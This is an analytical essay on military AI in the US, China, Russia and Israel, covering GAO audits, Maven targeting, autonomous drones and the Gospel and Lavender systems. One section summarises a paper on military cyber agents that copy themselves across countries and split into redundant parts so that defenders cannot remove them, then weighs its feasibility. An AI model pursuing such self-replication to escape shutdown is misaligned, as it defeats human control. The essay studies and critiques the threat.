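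An AI error can do more harm on a classified network than in a report to Congress. The Pentagon keeps these networks separate from the public internet and uses them to store intelligence and war plans. The same model that summarises procurement rules on an ordinary network could, with the right access, summarise intelligence about a proposed bombing target. Hegseth wants models available at every level of classification. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with a group of technology companies to put their AI on classified networks, though press reports differ on the number of companies.

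These agreements allow the companies to supply the networks but don't show which units use the models, or for what. Until officials describe actual work, the classified rollout is best treated as announced rather than confirmed. Hegseth also ordered that contracts for AI services permit "any lawful use", and the Pentagon's insistence on such terms led to a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Such a clause removes the supplier's own limits, leaving the law and the Pentagon's policies to restrain the user.

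### The ten projects that GAO examined

GAO's October report is more specific than the strategy, but it covers only ten of the 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon had reported by February 2026. GAO questioned ten officials about those ten uses and did not set out to test whether the systems work.

*В США намерены расширить внедрение ИИ в боевые системы* (2026), published by the Azerbaijani news agency Report on 26 November, describes seven of the ten projects. The article doesn't give the title of the GAO document it draws on. But the number of projects and the mixture of target recognition and AI agents both match the October report, so there is little reason to suppose that a later inventory exists.

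| Project | Organisation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors that find and track enemy drones, for the XM30 infantry fighting vehicle | Army | Announced |
| Target recognition on uncrewed vessels | Navy and partners | In testing or early use |
| CHAOS, joint operation of air and sea drones from different makers | Special Operations Command | In testing |
| AI agents for cyber operations | Cyber Command and Johns Hopkins University | In testing |
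| AI agents for battalions and smaller units | Marine Corps | In testing |
| Search for military objects in satellite images and video | Intelligence agencies | In use |
| Detection of threats among objects in orbit | Space Force | In testing or early use |

Report describes the Navy and Space Force projects with a Russian verb meaning "are introducing", which could refer to a trial or the first real missions.

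The Army is still developing the XM30, one of the programmes in GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment*. Its crew, like a ship's crew facing a missile, will have little time to react. A small attack drone flying at 100 km/h covers a kilometre in 36 seconds, but a soldier who first notices it at 300 metres has only about 11 seconds left. Software that watches constantly in every direction could give the soldier most of those 36 seconds. A false alarm might waste ammunition or bring down a friendly drone, which is much less harmful than a false alarm about a vehicle with people in it.

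On an uncrewed vessel, target recognition must distinguish a warship from a tanker, or an attack boat from a fishing boat. The consequences depend on whether the vessel is armed and whether it reports what it finds or acts on it. The phrase "automatic target recognition" covers both reporting and acting.

CHAOS addresses the problem that each manufacturer tends to supply its own control software, so a unit with four kinds of drone may need four control stations and four trained crews. Common software would let one crew give a single order, such as to search a stretch of coast, and have the aircraft and boats divide the work among themselves. Hegseth's strategy supports this by requiring suppliers to open their interfaces to other companies' products. The more drones one crew directs, the less attention it can give to each, and at some point the crew is supervising the group's task and no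 longer the individual drones.

The Marine Corps is testing agents for units that have lost contact with headquarters. The Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 was nearly in that position, and its crew lacked an outside view of the airspace. An agent might remind such a crew of something it has overlooked, such as friendly flights due that hour, if someone has loaded the schedule. But an agent that works only from the unit's own sensors adds no independent information and can repeat a sensor error in confident language.

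Six of the ten officials reported that their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, according to an NPR story carried by KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Identifying risks may be a sign of careful work, so the systems of the four teams that reported none are not necessarily safer. To judge a system's safety, an outsider would need its rates of misses and false alarms under realistic conditions.

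The Space Force project to find weapons disguised as debris shows why. As with the Patriots in 2003, harmless objects far outnumber real targets. Suppose the software examines 40,000 objects, ten of which are weapons, and wrongly flags one in a hundred harmless objects. Analysts would receive about 400 false alarms and at most ten real ones. If the software wrongly flagged only one in 10,000, they would receive about four false alarms. The same inventory entry would fit both versions, although the first might be nearly useless and the second excellent.

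The total of 378 may also be too low. In 2022, GAO found that the Pentagon's inventory left out classified activities. The Pentagon's research and engineering office estimates that it knows of only 70 to 80 per cent of what the services are developing in fields such as AI, according to The Washington Times (2026).

### Whether anyone could recall a cyber agent

According to Report, the Cyber Command project collects data from several sources and presents them through a language model. This could be little more than a convenient display for human operators. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) of the Australian National University worry about programs that plan and carry out cyberattacks entirely by themselves. They think states will build such agents and could then permanently lose control of them.

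The argument starts from a difference between machines and software. A drone that escapes its operators runs out of fuel and ammunition, so the damage resembles an industrial accident. Software needs no resupply and can copy itself. If an agent spreads copies to computers in many countries, shutting down one machine or data centre doesn't stop it. It might also split itself into parts that run on different machines, with spare copies of each. The remaining parts could then replace any that defenders removed, and the defenders could never be sure they had found every part.

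Dubber and Lazar expect governments to take this risk because they can coerce an enemy if they are able to damage its power or water supply. A small state without nuclear weapons might even want an agent that would retaliate after its leaders were dead or cut off. If several states fear falling behind, each has a reason to deploy its agent before testing it fully.

Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that no public evidence shows such an agent in operation. In 2025, AI tools could already help with every stage of an attack, but they were weakest at the last, where the agent has to pursue its objective in a real network without guidance. Running a large model on scattered machines is also difficult. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes and needs about 18 hours to cross a 100-megabit connection. If ten machines share the work and each handover takes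 a twentieth of a second, the model needs half a second for every word or piece of a word, or more than eight minutes for a plan of 1,000 pieces. Dubber and Lazar regard these as engineering problems that a well-funded state could solve within a few years. Smaller models would ease them, and an agent waiting for the right day to attack a power grid would not need to plan quickly.

Some critics would object that autonomous agents are too brittle, since today's models fail in unfamiliar situations and defenders would deliberately mislead them. Dubber and Lazar reply that computer networks are easier to interpret than a battlefield, because data travels in labelled packets under published rules. They also note that two self-spreading programs, WannaCry and NotPetya, did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017, although neither could adapt.

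The comparison helps them less than it seems to. Those programs spread quickly partly because each was only a few hundred kilobytes, while a capable language model is about a million times larger. A security researcher also halted most of WannaCry's spread on its first day by registering a web address that the program checked before running. A better-designed agent would not have that weakness, but the episode shows that people can find flaws in code that is already spreading online.

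Dubber and Lazar answer the related objection that such large copies would be noticed by pointing out that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from large companies without anyone noticing in time. This is persuasive about poorly monitored networks, but less so about the powerful hardware the copies would need, because its owners pay for the electricity and may notice someone else using it.

They also doubt that an international ban would help. A state can't prove what cyberweapons it has without revealing the software flaws they exploit, which would make the weapons useless, and stolen code spreads more easily than uranium. They prefer keeping such tools from proxies and criminals, developing defences against them, and giving power and water plants separate networks and manual controls. The last measure is worth its cost even if they are wrong about the agents, because it also protects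 against human hackers.

American officers describe a much more restrained use of agents. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said his staff decide every day which risks an agent may handle, and that "we have not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf", according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. His agents look for intruders inside the Pentagon's own network, where he has the authority to disconnect a machine. That authority would not extend to an agent sent into foreign networks, and Eubank was describing only current practice.

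### Uncrewed jets, cheap attack drones and the budget

The Air Force is testing uncrewed jets, called collaborative combat aircraft, that would fly alongside its crewed fighters and carry extra missiles or sensors. Two competing prototypes, from General Atomics and Anduril, first flew in 2025. A fighter pilot can't steer a second jet during a battle, so software has to fly it and avoid collisions while the pilot assigns it tasks such as searching an area. Air Force officials have said that a person will decide whether to use weapons. This requires a working radio link, which any capable enemy would try to jam.

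The Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS), by contrast, is in use. It is a one-way attack drone, meaning it destroys itself when it hits its target, and its makers modelled it on Iran's Shahed. US Central Command sent a squadron of them to the Middle East in December 2025 and announced their first use in combat during the war with Iran.

A LUCAS drone costs about $35,000, and a Patriot interceptor missile costs about $4 million. A defender who fires one Patriot missile to shoot down one LUCAS spends more than a hundred times as much as the attacker, who may be satisfied even if most of his drones never reach their targets. The defender's solution is to find a cheaper way to shoot drones down.

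Central Command says LUCAS is designed to operate autonomously. That may mean only that the drone flies without a pilot to coordinates that a person entered before launch, as cruise missiles have done for decades. The Pentagon would define it as an autonomous weapon only if its software selected the target, and the word "autonomously" in a press release isn't enough to show that it does.

The budget has the same ambiguity. The Pentagon's request for fiscal 2026, the first with a separate section for autonomy, included $13.4 billion in that section. Of this, $9.4 billion was for uncrewed aircraft, including those flown remotely by a pilot. The total is therefore a better measure of the growth of uncrewed equipment than of how much the software decides. Congress must also provide the money, and a manufacturer must deliver, before any unit has a new drone.

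### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a military command devoted to drones and robots. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Brandi Vincent, 2026) reports that he drew the lesson from Ukraine that no single type of drone wins a war, and that an army needs an organisation built to adapt. The new command would bring buyers, engineers and fighting units together so that they could quickly change a product after finding a fault at the front. He named the team preparing it Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English archers with cheap longbows defeated armoured French knights.

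The command has only been announced so far. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that the project's leaders had set deadlines in a one-page memo two days earlier. They planned to send guidance to the forces and instructions on new careers in robotics by 4 December, consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of the month, and nominate a four-star commander by 7 January 2027. The command should reach a first working capability by 1 October 2027.

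Congress must authorise a new combatant command. If it doesn't, the project's leaders wrote, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", so parts of the plan could still go ahead. They describe the mission as building affordable uncrewed systems quickly and "winning the cost exchange". Their description doesn't cover how much those systems may decide for themselves.

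## What procurement notices and captured hardware show about China and Russia

American officials have to explain their AI projects to Congress and its auditors. Researchers have no comparable audits from China or Russia, so they rely on indirect evidence. For China, they read procurement notices, in which the armed forces ask companies to build things. For Russia, they study drones recovered in Ukraine, along with military journals and the chat groups where Russian drone engineers discuss their work.

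### Purchase requests and dismantled drones

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined more than 9,000 purchase requests that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), published in 2023 and 2024. Each request describes a product and invites companies to bid for it. The researchers used keywords and a language model to pick AI-related requests out of a larger collection, a method from an earlier CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025). The model translated each request into English, and the researchers read a large share of them, checking the Chinese text. They largely left robots and autonomous vehicles for later studies.

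Procurement notices show what the PLA wanted to try in those two years, but not whether a company delivered the product, whether it worked, or whether any unit uses it. Most requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, so they were probably for experiments. By the standard applied to American projects, nearly all of these products count only as announced.

The 9,000 requests may include some that involve no AI, because a request counted as AI-related if it covered data collection or hardware that might support AI. The PLA wrote the requests largely to attract companies that had never worked for it, and it doesn't publish classified purchases. The requests have since disappeared from the web, and Probasco and colleagues don't cite individual ones, so their reading is hard for others to check.

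Ukrainian military intelligence keeps the main collection of physical evidence on Russia, a database of foreign parts found in Russian weapons that listed more than 5,350 electronic components in January 2026. For CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar selected the 705 drone parts that could support AI: 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors. American companies made about 57 per cent of the processors, 69 per cent of the memory and 38 per cent of the sensors. Chinese companies made less than 9 per cent of the total, although many Western chips reach Russia through China and Hong Kong.

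A part found in a drone is often weak evidence of what the drone could do. Bondar counted every processor that could in theory run AI software. Nvidia pointed out to Tom's Hardware, for *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*, that its small Jetson Orin computer, one of the most discussed parts, is also popular with students and start-ups.

A missing part can be more informative than one that is present, because its absence may rule out a function. The Russian company Kronshtadt has promoted AI-assisted drones and swarms since 2021. Ukrainian specialists who took apart its Orion drones found no computer of the kind usually needed to run AI in flight, and CSIS found no public evidence that Kronshtadt's swarms had reached the front. But investigators can examine only drones that came down fairly intact, and Ukraine, which is at war with Russia,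 decides which findings to release.

### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese leaders describe the PLA's modernisation as a progression. Mechanisation brought in advanced machinery, "informatization" connects it through networks, and "intelligentization" uses AI to analyse the resulting data and speed up decisions. The government's 2017 AI plan called for AI to support command, war-gaming and equipment. In October 2022 Xi Jinping promised at the Communist Party congress to "speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities", according to a Nikkei article reposted by SoylentNews.

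Chinese planners expect the next kind of warfare to be "intelligentized". PLA doctrine treats information as decisive in war, so the aim is to paralyse an enemy by striking its communications, sensors and command posts. For example, if a group of American ships depended on a radar aircraft for early warning of low-flying missiles, a planner following this doctrine would attack the aircraft or its data link first, to leave the ships with seconds of warning instead of minutes. AI is supposed to find such weak points by searching more data than a staff could read.

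Chinese specialists are less confident about military AI than the slogans suggest. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reviewed 59 journal articles that PLA officers, defence engineers and academics published between 2020 and 2022. Many of the writers saw AI as a chance to catch up with or overtake the United States, but worried that the PLA was still behind in developing and fielding it. The articles are now at least four years old, and their writers may have had a reason to stress the gap, since a military that feels behind tends to spend more on research.

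### What the PLA asked companies to build

Most of the targeting requests that Probasco and colleagues found concern the first three steps of the kill chain: find, fix and track. One is for software that recognises camouflaged people, and others are for ways to combine satellite radar, photographs and video. A few concern assessment, such as using drone pictures to measure damage to buildings. Requests for the engage step are rarer, though some are for technology to help missiles distinguish a target from background clutter. Since the study left out most robots and autonomous vehicles, this pattern is poor evidence about whether the PLA wants weapons that attack by themselves.

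Other PLA requests are for decision-support systems, including software that collects news, social media posts and business data and predicts unrest or political tension. Another system would control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Probasco and colleagues suggest that such tools particularly appeal to the PLA because its leaders distrust their own officers' judgment. That reason is worrying because a commander who installs software to make up for weak officers is unlikely to encourage them to overrule it.

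The PLA also wants to reduce American advantages at sea, especially in submarines. A submarine's noise is faint and hard to separate from the noise of the ocean. Layers of water at different temperatures also bend sound, so a submarine can hide beneath one. Several requests are for maps of normal ocean noise, salinity and temperature, which software could use as a baseline for detecting anomalies. Others are for software that identifies submarines from sonar data or tracks ships by combining data from several sensors. Fisheries scientists collect much of the same ocean data, so the purpose of a particular request is often uncertain.

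The requests about space are even harder to interpret. The Chinese word *mubiao* can mean a military target or any object for a sensor to detect, so a request for "target detection" in orbit may be for attacking satellites or for avoiding debris. Probasco and colleagues acknowledge this and add that "algorithm" in these requests may refer to ordinary orbital mechanics.

Requests for tools to manipulate information are more explicit. One describes a library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages. An operator could use it to replace a person's face in a video or generate a scene with a matching voice. Another is for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet. The PLA also wants to detect fakes and to model how a rumour spreads through a social network.

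Some requests for cameras at military bases set accuracy targets, such as fewer than one "erroneous capture" in 10 million. A different request specifies a system that stores five million faces. If the target means one wrong match in 10 million comparisons, a system of that size would still produce about one false match for every two strangers who walked past. Probasco and colleagues report no comparable figures for the targeting software, where a wrong match could kill someone.

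A later CSET article, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, says that the Chinese military is "actively adopting" commercial language models. It again cites purchasing documents, including requests to deploy models from leading Chinese companies, so this too is evidence of demand rather than use.

### Swarms and combat aircraft on display

China's military parade in September 2025 featured uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and combat aircraft designed to fly alongside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The parade did not show whether the software in these systems works or whether units have trained with them.

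The boldest claim about swarms comes from China's state broadcaster CCTV, which showed one operator running more than 200 fixed-wing drones in a test. Al Bayan's *200 طائرة في شبكة واحدة… الصين تفتح باب "الحرب الآلية"*, an Arabic account of the broadcast, reports that each vehicle launches 48 drones, so a swarm of 200 needs at least five vehicles. The operator gives a general order, and the drones use onboard software to exchange information, divide up the work and adjust their routes. Central control would be much harder, because the number of pairs that might collide rises from 45 with ten drones to 19,900 with 200.

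CCTV reported that the drones kept operating under jamming, even after losing contact with the operator. But a PLA university supervised the test, and an enemy would not disclose its jamming frequencies in advance. The Vietnamese news site Báo Mới, in *Triển lãm Chu Hải 2026* (2026), cautions that a swarm that flies a programmed scenario may still be unable to organise itself in battle. Al Bayan's account also leaves open whether the drones could choose their targets, which matters more for human control than the number of drones.

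A Chinese state-owned company planned to show an upgraded version of its Hongshan control system at the Zhuhai airshow in December 2026. Like the American CHAOS project, Hongshan connects different types of drones, ground vehicles and boats. According to Global Times' *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026* (2026), it also combines reconnaissance data, simulates the battle, generates strike plans and assesses the results. The newspaper, which is owned by the Chinese state, relies on the company's own description and doesn't report who approves a plan.

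A second state-linked product, the FH-97A combat drone, appeared at the same airshow in what looked like full size. Its makers had shown an earlier version in 2021 and a redesign in 2022. The aircraft now has air force markings, and there are photographs of a flight test, but UA.News' *China shows apparently full-sized FH-97A drone in Zhuhai* (2026) notes that the markings don't prove it has entered service. It is best described as "in testing".

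There is better evidence that the WZ-7, a high-altitude reconnaissance drone, is in use. Chinese state media reported in 2021 that the air force already had it in service, according to the Daily Times' *China shows off new drones and jets at Zhuhai airshow*. It patrols borders and the sea, which a drone can do without software that selects targets.

### What Russian drones do when jammed

A pilot who steers a drone by video needs one radio link for the picture and another for commands, and the drone often needs satellite navigation as well. Jamming can block all three. Russian engineers have responded by moving some of the pilot's work onto the drone.

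The cheapest widely used example is the Molniya, a foam and plywood aircraft that reportedly cost about $300 at first and costs about $5,000 with better cameras and a satellite link. The operator finds a target on the screen and locks on to it. The onboard software then follows a moving shape that stands out from its background and corrects the flight path until the drone hits, even if the radio link fails. The software doesn't recognise what the shape is, so if a tractor passed in front of a tank at the wrong moment, it might well follow the tractor.

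CSIS reports that all the mass-produced versions of the Molniya have this function. In September 2025, Russian forces launched about 2,200 of one version, the Molniya-2, and about 400 Lancets. The Lancet is a more sophisticated loitering munition that costs around $50,000, and one operator described a similar aid that takes over in the final approach. With both drones, a person normally chooses the target and the software finishes the attack.

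Russia's V2U loitering munition carries a warhead of up to 3 kg and has a range of 40 to 60 km. It can apparently navigate without satellites by comparing its camera's view of the ground with stored photographs, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025). Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence believes the V2U can also search for and select targets by itself.

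V2U drones that came down in June and July 2025 had a modem that let an operator steer them over a mobile phone network. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or other external link, according to CSIS. Without a link, nobody can steer the drone, call it back or correct its choice of target after launch.

That alone doesn't prove that the V2U selects its own targets. Like the American LUCAS drone, it may only be flying to preset coordinates. The software is stronger evidence. The V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, a freely available program that draws boxes around objects in a picture and gives each one a label and a confidence score. A developer can set the score at which the drone attacks. Lowering this threshold makes the drone miss fewer real targets but attack more wrong objects. CSIS doesn't give the V2U's threshold or its list of labels. CSIS also says the drone recognises things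 by contrast, shape and motion rather than by classifying them, which is odd because YOLOv5 normally classifies objects.

CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone. "Likely" is appropriate, and the case is stronger than it was in June 2025, when the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) gave a more sceptical assessment. Investigators recovered the drones without modems several months after that paper was published.

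### From drone video to artillery fire

Much of Russia's progress has come from simpler software that connects drone crews with artillery. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* describes one such system, Glaz/Groza, which became fairly widespread by August 2025. The drone operator places a crosshair on a target and marks it with one click. Glaz works out the coordinates and sends them to a tablet running Groza, which uses stored firing tables to calculate how to aim the gun. A fire direction officer passes the result to the gun crew. After the first shell lands, the operator moves the crosshair to the impact point, and Groza calculates a correction.

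The correction is important because small measuring errors grow with distance. Over flat ground, the distance to the target is roughly

distance = height ÷ tan(angle of the camera below the horizon)

A drone camera 500 metres up and pointing 30 degrees below horizontal is aimed at a spot about 866 metres ahead. If the true angle is 29 degrees, the spot is about 902 metres ahead, so a one-degree error moves the shell's aim point by about 36 metres.

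Russian crews used to do this by voice and by hand. CSIS reports that the software has cut the time from detecting a target to hitting it from hours to a few minutes. None of the steps CSIS describes requires machine learning. A person still finds the target and an officer still orders the fire, but there is much less time to reconsider.

The newer Svod system is meant to give front-line commanders a shared picture from satellites, drones and other intelligence. The defence ministry planned to begin trials in autumn 2025. An earlier system with similar aims failed because of unreliable data links and jamming. United24 Media's *Russia Is Rolling Out an AI Command System Called Svod*, a Ukrainian account of a Forbes analysis, attributes the project partly to a shortage of experienced junior officers. If so, Russia is using AI for much the same reason as China, with the same risk that inexperienced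 officers will follow it too readily.

### Whether China and Russia accept fewer limits

Russian doctrine gives little support to the argument, sometimes made by American supporters of faster adoption, that China and Russia accept fewer limits on military AI than the United States does. In the Russian military journals that CSIS examined, AI analyses data and recommends actions, while the commander decides and remains responsible. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2024) found the same insistence on human control for the near future, but also an expectation that machines will eventually replace people in military operations.

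In diplomatic talks, Russian officials have argued for minimal restrictions on fully autonomous weapons. A draft Russian AI law from March 2026 exempts defence, but this is weak evidence that Russia is unusually permissive, because the European Union's AI Act also exempts military uses. The V2U drone is much better evidence. If CSIS is right about it, Russia has used a weapon that finds and attacks targets with no human able to intervene, in places where civilians may be present. Russia may have done this more out of necessity than principle, since a drone without a radio link is very hard to jam, and any army facing the same jamming would be tempted to do the same.

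China has repeatedly called for international limits on fully autonomous weapons, according to CSIS. On paper, this position is stricter than American policy, which doesn't prohibit such weapons, but it would restrict little if Beijing defined "fully autonomous" narrowly. Neither the purchase requests nor the airshows provide evidence that Chinese units have a new weapon that picks its own targets, so that claim is unproven for China, though it is plausible for one family of Russian drones. The United States, meanwhile, is removing some of its own barriers under Hegseth's strategy.

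| | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time a person has | No public figure per target | No reliable figure | A few minutes from detection to impact with Glaz/Groza, none after launch with the newer V2U |
| Steps given to software | Maven helps find targets and match weapons to them, and a user orders the strike | Requests mostly cover find, fix and track, but actual use is unknown | Final approach in the Molniya, probably everything from find to engage in the V2U |
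| Checks on errors | Published policy and audits, but few error rates | No public audits or field results | A database of drone strikes, with no outside audit |

The Russian database could in principle be a better check than anything the Pentagon has published, but much of what outsiders know about it comes from a defence ministry video that CSIS considers probable propaganda. Since mid-2025 the ministry has collected drone video and linked it to each operator's identification number, so instructors can see whose skills are improving. The ministry set up the database to record enemy losses, and its staff also use the footage to train AI. If they record a burning civilian van as a destroyed military vehicle, software trained on that footage will learn to treat similar vans as military targets.

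## Software that proposes targets, as observed in war

China's purchase requests show only what its armed forces hoped to buy, but the United States and Israel have used targeting software in wars that journalists and investigators have since examined. Most of the evidence comes from anonymous officials and soldiers, and neither military has published how often its software was right in combat.

### From data feed to damage assessment

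Before the Maven Smart System, American targeting staff spent most of their time gathering information. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, from which the software grew, put the share at 97 per cent, leaving 3 per cent for analysis, according to CSIS. Staff moved each target's details by hand through eight or nine separate systems.

Maven brings that work onto one map. Suppose its computer-vision software, which recognises objects in pictures, has boxed and labelled a rocket launcher beside a warehouse. An analyst then validates the label by confirming or rejecting it. This establishes only whether the picture shows a launcher, not whether the launcher is a wreck or whether a hundred people are sheltering in the warehouse.

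The user then picks from the weapons that Maven proposes. The criteria on the screen, such as distance and fuel, measure how easily a weapon can reach the launcher. Estimating how much of the warehouse it would destroy is a separate calculation. The user orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through whatever cameras are in range. Aerial video can confirm that the launcher is burning but can miss civilians killed inside the collapsed warehouse.

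Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg reported in 2024, says Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. CSIS says Maven has improved dramatically since its early exercises but gives no newer accuracy rate. Analysts validating Maven's detections can reject false ones, such as a bus marked as a target, but they may not notice a launcher the software missed, because its purpose is to spare them from looking at everything.

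### What language models add

Computer vision marks objects, and a language model lets the user ask about them in ordinary words. The model can also search thousands of detections for a pattern over time, such as a launcher that returns to the same warehouse every third night. Palantir's tools for Maven let staff ask questions about documents they have uploaded and build assistants for particular jobs. One tool helps them work out which intelligence they may share with allies, a notoriously slow process.

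An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produced Maven's computer-vision models, told the journalist Katrina Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and language models had made it another five times faster. Together that would be a fiftyfold gain, which can only apply to the work the software does. Suppose a target takes ten hours of staff time, nine for collecting and sorting data and one for judging whether to attack. Software that works fifty times faster would cut the nine hours to about 11 minutes, and the whole job would take 1 hour 11 minutes. Most of the remaining time is spent on judgment, so a commander who wants to go much faster would have to shorten it.

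Anthropic's Claude supplied these functions during the war with Iran, while the company and the Pentagon were disputing the terms of its contract. The Ukrainian site Hvylya, relaying The Washington Post, reports that Maven and Claude together suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. That account doesn't separate the two programs' work. The coordinates would normally come from Maven, the mapping software, but either program could have produced the ranking.

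### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The most quoted evidence for Maven's value comes from exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the targeting cell for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in American history. CSIS dates the result to exercises in 2023 and 2024, while Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) date it to 2022 in *Beyond Targeting*. They add that the corps' first experiment with Maven, in August 2020, did not go especially well, so the improvement required practice as well as the software.

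An exercise is easier than a war, because its organisers know where the targets are and the staff are not under fire. The result is still impressive, and it is plausible if most of the 2,000 people were moving data between systems. But any of them might also have noticed an old or odd entry while moving the data, and a cell of 20 has far fewer chances to do so.

Maven spread quickly after these exercises. It had 20,000 active users in 2025, and every American combatant command had licences by early 2026. CSIS estimates that it now has about 80,000, assuming the number has kept doubling every six months, as Palantir claims. NATO allies also use the software. In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a programme of record, a permanent programme with its own place in the budget. The Pentagon's request for fiscal 2027 includes $2.3 billion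 for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network.

### The first day in Iran

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, has called the American air campaign against Iran the first large combat operation that AI really drove, according to Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026). He was describing his own company's product, but Pentagon officials have made similar claims. Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, said that American forces used Maven to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Breaking Defense. Defence staff were also using 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words that a language model reads or writes) a day. The token count shows heavy use, but not what the staff asked or whether the answers were correct.

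CSIS describes the first day's total of more than 1,000 targets as ten times what was possible before Maven. Whether the software explains the increase depends on how many of those targets were already on a list. Nobody has published that number, but it was probably most of them. Central Command was working from its long-standing list, and in the last days of February its planners were choosing strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. Barracks and headquarters don't move, so staff can identify them years ahead.

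The later pace is also consistent with a prepared list running out. The campaign averaged about 340 targets a day over the 38 days, a third of the first day's total, and after three weeks had settled at between 300 and 500 a day, according to Al-Monitor. Tired crews or a shortage of missiles would also cause such a drop.

Maven still helped prepare the list. Staff used to spend hours working out how proposed targets fitted the aims of an operation. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg investigation. For a fixed target, the software's main contribution may therefore be to turn an old database entry into a strike proposal very quickly, which helps only if the entry is still accurate.

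### The Gospel

Israel's air force ran out of targets in the Gaza wars of 2014 and 2021. The military set up a targets directorate in 2019 to solve this problem. The directorate uses the Gospel, software that mainly recommends buildings and equipment to attack. Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, developed the software.

The Israeli military has not disclosed exactly what data the Gospel uses. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank friendly to Israel's military, told NPR in 2023 that the sources probably include phone messages, satellite images, drone video and seismic sensors. Other programs sort this material first. The Gospel then searches it for patterns that resemble known targets and sends a recommendation to an analyst, who decides whether to pass it on to the forces. The Israeli military itself described the analyst's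 role in a November 2023 blog post.

Claims about the Gospel's output differ widely. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until 2023, said that the directorate's "machine" produced 100 targets a day in the 11-day war of May 2021, compared with 50 a year previously, and that the military attacked half of them. That would make about 550 attacks, but other accounts credit the Gospel with about 200 of the 1,500 targets that Israel struck in that war, so Kochavi may have been counting the whole directorate's work. Tal Mimran, a lecturer at the Hebrew University who has worked with the government on targeting, estimated to NPR that the Gospel could produce 200 targets in 10 to 12 days, while 20 officers would produce 50 to 100 in 300 days. His estimate fits the lower number and would still make the Gospel at least 50 times faster than the officers.

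Misztal's institute also found a fault in the training data after the 2021 war. The Gospel had learned from examples of targets but had no examples of things that analysts had examined and cleared, because the military had thrown those records away. If every weapons store in the data has a guarded door and lorries arriving at night, and the data include no guarded bakery with night deliveries, a program cannot learn that these signs are poor evidence. Misztal hoped that the military had since corrected this.

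In the war that began in October 2023, the directorate had identified more than 12,000 targets by early November, and Israel reported striking more than 22,000 by mid-December. NPR could not establish how many of these came from the Gospel. After targets were approved, another program, Fire Factory, calculated munition loads, assigned the targets to aircraft and drones, and proposed a schedule, which reportedly cut hours of planning to minutes.

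### Lavender and the army's denials

Lavender lists people instead of buildings. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published accounts from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers and also shared the accounts with The Guardian. The officers said Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, most of them junior.

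According to +972, Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. The magazine cites a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200 that describes evidence such a program could use, including being in a chat group with a known militant and changing phones often. The book is only indirect evidence of what Lavender uses. Both behaviours are also common among innocent people in a war, who join neighbourhood chat groups and replace lost phones.

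The officers said that the military approved wide use of Lavender after checking a sample of its list and finding it 90 per cent accurate. One of them spent about 20 seconds on each target and called himself a "stamp of approval". According to +972, officers mainly checked that the target was a man. Another program, Where's Daddy?, sent an alert when a marked man came home, and the air force then often bombed the house, sometimes with unguided bombs to save more expensive ones. One officer defended the method, arguing that a junior militant did not justify much staff time during a war, so the army had to accept the software's margin of error.

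The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It called the software a database for comparing intelligence sources, and denied that it was a list of people whom soldiers may attack. It said its orders require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to assess the expected civilian harm in each case. It also said that most of the munitions it uses are precision-guided.

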